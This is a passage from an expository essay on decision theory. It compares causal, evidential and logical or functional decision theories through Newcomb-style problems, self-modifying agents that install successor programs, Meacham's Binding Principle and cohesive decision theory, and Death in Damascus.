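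Even consistent cooperation with a copy would not distinguish LDT from Son-of-CDT, because both cooperate with copies made after installation. A tester could look for a cutoff by describing two equally accurate predictors to a model: one that ran the model's final version, and one that studied only the model's developers before training began. Only a model with a cutoff at training should treat them differently, one-boxing against the first and two-boxing against the second. The tester would need to repeat the comparison in different words and with real rewards, since the model might otherwise just recall an answer it had read.

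## Whether the program counts for or against causal decision theory

If a predictor is going to examine an agent's code, a designer who follows CDT will program the agent to decline the $1,000, though she would take it herself. Defenders of CDT see no conflict in this, because writing the program influences whether the predictor fills the opaque box, while declining the money does not. Critics reply that a theory of rational choice shouldn't advise its followers to stop following it.

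### One theory applied to two acts

*Why one-box?*, an imaginary dialogue posted on LessWrong, sets out the defence of CDT. The two-boxer in the dialogue agrees that one-boxing agents end up richer, and even that people should follow a theory that one-boxes in every future Newcomb's problem where the predictor has yet to make its forecast. But she credits a decision only with the winnings it causes. In her view, a one-boxer gets the million because of the kind of agent it was when the predictor examined it, and its decision at the boxes costs it $1,000. By this measure, CDT gives good advice both before and after the prediction. Installing one-boxing before an 8am scan raises the agent's expected winnings by $979,000, and taking both boxes afterwards would raise them by another $1,000.

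*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an academic's online essay, brings a similar distinction from moral philosophy into the dispute. A criterion of rightness is a standard for judging acts, and a decision procedure is a method for choosing them. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, may do more good by almost never lying than by calculating the consequences of each lie. If CDT is a criterion of rightness, it can likewise recommend that an agent use some other procedure.

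The comparison with chess is imperfect. Players need rules of thumb because they can't calculate far enough ahead, whereas a CDT agent would install one-boxing even if it could calculate everything. A closer parallel is the utilitarian who does less good after accepting utilitarianism, perhaps because other people begin to suspect that he is using them. His trouble, like the CDT agent's, comes from how others respond to the way he chooses.

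The essay's main objection to functional decision theory shows how far the verdict on an act can differ from the verdict on a program. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but a predictor, now long dead, put a bomb in it if she forecast that the agent would go right. She made her forecast by simulating the agent, a method that fails once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she forecast "right", so the bomb is there. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left-hand box and burning to death, because agents disposed to do that almost never find a bomb. The essay calls this implausible and argues that an agent should take the better box when it knows exactly what each one will do to it.

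A designer who follows CDT would still program her agent to go left if she could program it before the simulation. An agent that goes right loses $100 every time, while an agent that goes left burns once in a trillion trillion cases. Going left is the better program unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Anyone who finds the program sensible and the act absurd is judging them separately, as CDT requires. If the designer was born after the predictor died, then according to CDT she should program the agent to go right.

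### Rachel and Irene

Arbital quotes a story by the philosopher James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, about two people in a version of Newcomb's problem. A psychologist has predicted whether each of them will accept or refuse $1,000, and has already put $1,000,000 in the account of anyone expected to refuse. Rachel accepts the $1,000 and gets nothing else. Irene refuses it and is a millionaire. Irene asks Rachel whether she doesn't wish she were the type to refuse.

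Joyce says that Rachel can and should admit that she wishes she were Irene's type. Irene had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while Rachel had a choice between nothing and $1,000. In wishing this, Rachel is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Given Irene's options, Rachel would have taken the extra $1,000.

Joyce adds that Rachel can do nothing now to change her type. Arbital objects that she is settling her type at that moment, because her type is whatever her algorithm is about to answer. It cites Gary Drescher's observation that a person who raises a hand today settles whether the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead to the hand going up. If that counts as control, then Rachel controls what type she was on Friday.

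A causal decision theorist can grant all this and still deny that it gives Rachel a reason to refuse. Raising a hand makes a description of the distant past true, but it doesn't cause anything to happen then. Rachel wants an event, namely a deposit in her account. To persuade her, Arbital would have to show that making a description of the past true is worth something even when it causes nothing in the past, which is where LDT and CDT differ.

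Rachel's wish gives her a reason to act if she can do something about it in time. On Thursday, CDT would have advised her to pay to become the type of person who refuses. A designer writing code that nobody has yet examined is in the same position as Rachel on Thursday. If the psychologist has already studied the designer and inferred what she will write, the designer is in the position Rachel was in later.

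### Paying at 7am and again at 8am

Critics find it harder to accept that a CDT agent will pay to undo its own precautions. Suppose Arbital's agent pays $100 at 7am for an armed assistant to stop it from taking both boxes. The predictor makes its forecast at 7.30am, and at 8am the agent pays another $100 to send the assistant away. If the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty, the agent leaves with $800, when it would have left with $1,000 if it had hired nobody.

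Arbital compares this to people paying $1 to throw a switch and then $1 to throw it back, which economists treat as a sign of irrationality. Arbital argues that an agent with constant goals shouldn't be able to predict that its preferences will reverse, although new information can change what it wants to do.

Paying to do something and later paying to undo it is not always foolish. A homeowner may pay to have storm shutters put up and pay again to have them taken down after the storm. By then, however, the shutters have protected the house, whereas the assistant achieves nothing if the predictor foresees the dismissal.

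The agent also takes the risk of a dismissal into account at 7am. Let *g* be its credence that someone will offer to send the assistant away, and suppose that a 99% accurate predictor will know whether the offer is coming. Compared with hiring nobody, the assistant is worth

$$979{,}000\,(1-g)-100-100\,g$$

The expected gain from hiring the assistant is positive unless *g* is above about 99.98%. Even if the agent is 99% sure that it will pay twice, it expects to gain $9,591 by hiring. The second payment is then a foreseeable cost of a good gamble, so the agent isn't simply wasting money.

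The conflict remains, because at 7am the agent would pay extra for an assistant nobody could dismiss, and at 8am it would also pay to get around that arrangement. This is the drift in the optimization target that Soares and Fallenstein describe. The agent wants the same things at both times, but at 8am it holds fixed a forecast that it did not hold fixed at 7am.

A defender of CDT can answer that the agent always applies the same standard, which is to bring about the best results from now on, and that the best action by that standard changes with its situation. Similarly, someone walking home by the shortest route turns left at one corner and right at another. But the walker at the first corner doesn't want to prevent the later right turn, whereas the CDT agent wants to stop its later self, even though it expects that self to share its goals and be at least as well informed. The defence explains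 why the best action changes, but leaves open whether a rational agent can be in conflict with itself in this way.

### Two predictors with the same knowledge

The conflict between times also produces the cutoff, which makes Son-of-CDT one-box against a predictor that scanned it at 8am and two-box against an equally accurate one that scanned it at 6am. This looks arbitrary to a critic, and it leaves the agent vulnerable to exploitation by anyone who has its original code.

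An experiment could show that installing a program at 7am affects the 8am predictor's forecast but not the 6am predictor's. Suppose that someone tossed a coin for each of a thousand agents at 7am to decide which program it would run, and that neither predictor could foresee the tosses. The 8am predictor would still be 99% accurate, and the one-boxing programs would earn far more. The 6am predictor's forecasts would be unrelated to the programs, and the two-boxing programs would earn $1,000 more on average.

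An LDT supporter can accept the result but question its relevance. The agents in the experiment don't choose their programs, and the coin breaks the link that made the 6am predictor accurate, which would stay intact if an agent chose for itself. The experiment measures what matters according to CDT, so it can confirm that the cutoff follows a causal boundary without showing that a rational agent should care about that boundary.

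Arbital objects that CDT needs a theory of rational decisions and a separate account of the complicated algorithm that a rational agent would force its future self to run, while LDT covers both with a single principle. Arbital compares this to a theory of belief on which people should weigh evidence in the usual way, except that they should believe whatever Fred from accounting tells them. We would be suspicious of such an exception.

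A causal decision theorist can also claim to have one principle, though, because the designer uses Lewis's formula both to write programs and to decide which boxes to take. The cutoff appears only in the resulting program, much as a signing date appears in a contract but not in contract law.

LDT also has to draw a line, which *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* places between predictors and mere statistical regularities. Suppose some physical condition makes people inclined to one-box and also, by a separate mechanism, puts money in their opaque boxes. Functional decision theory treats this like the smoking lesion and recommends two-boxing. Now suppose the mechanism includes a person who notices the condition, infers that its bearer will one-box, and puts the money in. The theory presumably switches to one-boxing. In intermediate cases, the person only half understands what she is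 doing. According to the paper, it is implausible that a tiny change in her understanding should reverse the advice. The CDT designer's calculation has no such jump, because it depends on how much the forecast would vary with the program, which is a matter of degree.

The essay also gives a reason to doubt that there is a fact about which processes run the same algorithm. Its example is a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign wherever ours prints none, and none wherever ours prints one. The two calculators compute different things if the sign means "negative" there, but the same thing in different notation if it means "positive". The physical facts about the machines are the same on either reading. An LDT agent needs an answer to such questions before it can tell which events depend on its output.

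CDT is also incomplete. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a detailed description of a machine contains transistors but no single node for "the agent's action", so somebody must decide where the action begins and ends. This is easier for a designer, who can point to the file she is about to write, than for an agent spread across several computers.

### The Binding Principle

Some defenders of CDT, including Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in the 2004 paper mentioned earlier, say that it gives bad results only to agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham extracts from their discussion what he calls the Binding Principle: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, that result does not count against the theory.

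The principle needs an exact definition of binding. Meacham treats binding as a set of extra options, each of which takes the agent straight to the outcome that some plan would have produced. An agent that rewrites its own program has such options. Willpower alone would not be enough, because an agent that carried out a plan against CDT's advice would no longer be following CDT.

In Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's example, which involves no predictor, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting one more cannot turn a finite number into an infinite one, so according to both CDT and EDT she should accept every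 piece, which leaves her with −9. If she could bind herself at the start to stop after 100 pieces, she would get nearly all of the apple and stay in Eden. By the Binding Principle, her expulsion shows only that binding is useful.

Meacham shows that the principle weakens CDT's position against EDT, although it might seem to excuse CDT in Newcomb's problem too, because a CDT agent that can bind itself before the scan gets rich. Causal decision theorists have often answered the question "why aren't you rich?" by pointing to cases in which EDT agents also do badly. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, for example, followers of both theories take both boxes and usually find only $1,000.

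Another concerns ten baseball games, each of which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win or lose. An EDT agent told that it will win prefers winning $2 to winning $1, and one told that it will lose prefers losing $1 to losing $2, so it always bets on the Red Sox and loses about $7 over the series. A CDT agent ignores the prediction, bets on the Yankees, and gains about $7.

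An EDT agent that could bind itself would avoid both losses. It would commit itself to one-boxing before it saw the boxes, and to backing the Yankees before it heard the announcements. Under the Binding Principle, then, neither case counts against EDT. An objection to CDT remains, because if a predictor makes its forecast before a CDT agent is born, the agent stays poor however freely it can bind itself.

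If an agent existed at 5am but could not rewrite itself until 7am, the principle excuses its losses to a predictor that scanned it at 6am, because the agent would have bound itself at 5am if it could. The principle does not excuse losses to a predictor that studied only the designer, before the agent existed.

Meacham rejects the principle anyway. He compares it to an older defence of CDT in Death in Damascus, where the traveller is better off if he can choose his city with a random device that Death can't predict. Some causal decision theorists concluded that a traveller without such a device is merely unfortunate. Meacham replies that a traveller with the device faces a different problem, and that doing well there doesn't excuse bad advice in the original one. Omniscience would help the traveller too, but nobody thinks this excuses a theory for advising ignorant people badly. Likewise,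 the fact that Eve would have been all right with the power to bind herself only shows that she would have been all right in a different situation.

He does accept a weaker principle. If no theory could avoid a bad result without binding, it would be unfair to blame one theory for it. But other theories can avoid these results. His example, cohesive decision theory, tells agents to do whatever they would have wanted to bind themselves to do at the outset. It ranks each complete strategy *S* by

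$$\text{CoEU}(S)=\sum_i c_0(w_i : S)\,u_0(w_i)$$

where *c*₀ and *u*₀ are the agent's initial credences and utilities, each *w* is a way the world might be, and the colon stands for either the causal or the evidential way of supposing that the agent follows *S*. An Eve who followed this rule could stop eating without having bound herself.

The causal version of Meacham's theory closely resembles the program that a CDT agent would install at the first moment of its life, so he proposes as a theory of rational choice something very like what CDT treats as a useful device. One difficulty is that the agent's first credences seem an arbitrary place to start. Meacham admits this and prefers the credences the agent ought to have had with no evidence. Another is that the rule assumes the agent will carry out its strategy, so it implies that an alcoholic should go to a bar to enjoy the atmosphere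 without drinking, even if she expects to give in. Finally, an agent following the causal version would still two-box if the predictor made its forecast before the agent's birth.

### Self-recommendation as a test

Meacham also gives an exact test for whether a theory recommends itself. The theory ranks complete strategies using an agent's credences and utilities at some time. It is self-recommending for that agent if what its followers would actually do is among the strategies it ranks highest.

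Some failures of this test are harmless. An agent that knows a coin landed heads, and knows it will forget this, would rather have its later self always bet on heads than follow any theory that relies on its later beliefs. An agent that expects its goals to change will want to restrain its later self for a similar reason. Meacham therefore considers only agents that expect to learn from evidence in the standard way, keep the same goals, and continue following the theory. Even for these agents, CDT fails in the Satan's apple case and EDT in the transparent boxes case.

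Passing the test shows little by itself, because the rule of choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet also passes. Arbital raises this objection even though it favours LDT, and compares coherent decisions to maps that agree. Good maps of a city agree with one another because they all match the city, but wrong maps can also agree. Arbital argues that coherence counts in LDT's favour only because LDT agents also do well and don't need to believe anything false.

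No sensible theory can pass in every environment, either. If a mind reader gave $1,000,000 to everyone who doesn't follow LDT, an LDT agent that learned of this in time would want to stop following LDT. A rule can be sure to pass everywhere only if it ignores the environment when choosing a successor, as the alphabetical rule does. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that, as far as they know, functional decision theory is stable in fair problems.

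Son-of-CDT also recommends itself in cases like the 6am and 8am scans, so a critic who relied on self-recommendation alone would have no objection to an agent once it had rewritten itself. Soares and Fallenstein, who don't rely on it alone, object to the rule CDT selects because it still gives in to a blackmailer who has the original code. If that rule were satisfactory, they write, it would not matter that CDT is unsatisfactory, because agents that could modify themselves would end up with good procedures. Whether giving in counts against CDT depends on whether an agent has any reason to refuse someone whose decision it can no longer affect, and CDT's recommendation of a different rule does not answer that question.

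### Several stable end points

An EDT agent would also rewrite itself, but its successor would differ from Son-of-CDT. At 7am, the agent considers what writing each program would be evidence for. If a forecast was based on a 6am scan and the agent hasn't learned what it was, the agent still has reason to write a one-boxing program, because doing so would be evidence that the box is full. If the agent has already seen the contents by 7am, no program it writes can be evidence about them. Its successor's cutoff therefore depends on what the agent knew at 7am, whereas the cutoff of a CDT agent's successor depends on what the agent could affect.

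The table compares the programs that a CDT agent, a simple EDT agent and an LDT agent that chooses whole policies would each install at 7am. In the last column, the predictor used a transparent box and the agent has already seen the million in it:

| Theory followed at 7am | Scan at 8am | Scan at 6am, contents unknown | Scan at 6am, million already seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | One-box | Two-box | Two-box |
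| EDT | One-box | One-box | Two-box |
| LDT | One-box | One-box | One-box |

None of the three agents would want the program in another row. The CDT agent calculates that the EDT agent's program wastes $1,000 in the middle column, while the EDT agent calculates that the CDT agent's program costs $979,000 there. An agent running any of these programs would also keep it, because the agent would evaluate possible successors by the same standard that produced the program.

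Some participants in online discussions conclude that decision theories are more like values than like beliefs about the world. Intelligent agents that start with different beliefs should eventually agree if they see enough of the same evidence. But agents with different goals may never come to share them, and agents with different decision theories would apparently settle on different rules. If so, a designer could not rely on a system to correct its decision theory, just as they could not rely on it to correct its goals. One participant suggested building systems that avoid acting on decision theories people might reject on reflection, and that help people think the matter through.

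Another participant thought this exaggerated the difference. Even beliefs converge only under certain conditions, since someone who gives a hypothesis zero probability will never accept it, whatever the evidence. Decision theories also converge to some extent. All three programs in the table one-box after an 8am scan, and all three would cooperate with a copy made after 7am. On this view, theories fall into classes, and most real minds might belong to the same one, although nobody has yet studied this.

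The comparison with values also assumes that an agent changes its theory only when its present theory ranks the change highly. People can also change their theory because they come to think it is mistaken. Spohn gave up two-boxing after decades, and not because he had calculated that doing so would have good effects. An artificial agent that could change its mind this way might leave any of the three rows, though it might also reason badly and end up with a worse theory.

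### What might change either side's mind

One commenter on *Why one-box?* thought it unproductive to argue over whether "rational" describes agents or decisions. But another pointed out that the disagreement is more than verbal, because a two-boxer who really faced the boxes would take both, while a one-boxer would leave the $1,000 behind.

Comparing winnings will not settle the matter, because the two sides measure them differently. Schwarz would give followers of each theory the same wide range of problems and see who does better, ignoring how the problems arose. By that measure, a CDT agent facing transparent boxes gets $1,000 more than a one-boxer, whether the second box is full or empty. But the two agents usually face different boxes, and before the forecast the CDT agent could expect $11,000 and the one-boxer $990,000. Schwarz accepts that this second comparison matters to an engineer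 who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime, and that purely selfish agents might do better with functional decision theory. He doesn't think the comparison shows which act is right. He also considers it obvious that someone facing ruin should pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid it, and admits that neither he nor his opponents can prove their case from neutral premises.

Raising the stakes can push people toward either choice. One commenter on the dialogue asked two-boxers to imagine that the predictor would spare their daughter's life, rather than pay a million, if it had predicted one-boxing. Another asked whether one-boxers would leave a box behind if both boxes were open and they could see that the lives of close friends depended on it. These examples may show how firmly people hold their views, but they don't add a new argument.

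A more serious challenge to CDT would be a case in which an agent's causal calculation conflicts with its own beliefs about what will happen. Arbital argues that this already occurs in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that two thirds of people one-box, and that a CDT agent who doesn't yet know what it will do uses that fraction as the probability that the opaque box is full. It then values two-boxing at $667,667, although two-boxers nearly always get $1,000. This objection is easy to answer, because once the agent realises that it will two-box, it can lower its credence that the box is full to 1%, which corrects its estimate for two-boxing to $11,000.

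That answer doesn't work in Death in Damascus. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that Death can predict everything except a truly random coin, and that the traveller values survival at $1,000,000. Leave aside the cost of travel, and suppose he has settled into thinking himself equally likely to go to either city, so that he also thinks Death equally likely to be in either. Someone offers him the coin for $1. His causal calculations are

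$$EU(\text{go to either city}) = 0.5\times 1{,}000{,}000 = 500{,}000$$

$$EU(\text{buy the coin}) = 0.5\times 1{,}000{,}000 - 1 = 499{,}999$$

The traveller declines the coin, even though he believes he will certainly die without it and has an even chance of surviving with it. A causal decision theorist can say that one of the two cities is safe, and that the coin is no more likely to send him there than his own choice. But the traveller knows he won't choose the safe city. Before Death made the prediction, a designer who followed CDT would have programmed him to buy the coin, because she would have been comparing certain death with an even chance of survival.

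Schwarz says he knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a problematic verdict, and that most causal decision theorists would not accept the examples Yudkowsky and Soares use against it. Someone who finds it unreasonable to refuse the coin has a reason to doubt CDT that concerns a single act, so causal decision theorists cannot answer that objection by distinguishing acts from programs.

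LDT's supporters have undertaken to give a general account of what depends on an algorithm's output, one that separates predictors from lesions without relying on intuition about each case. If every attempt gave absurd advice in some case, or left it unsettled which calculators compute the same sum, their claim to have a single principle would fail. If they also defined a fair problem clearly, a rival could test LDT by looking for a fair problem in which it loses.
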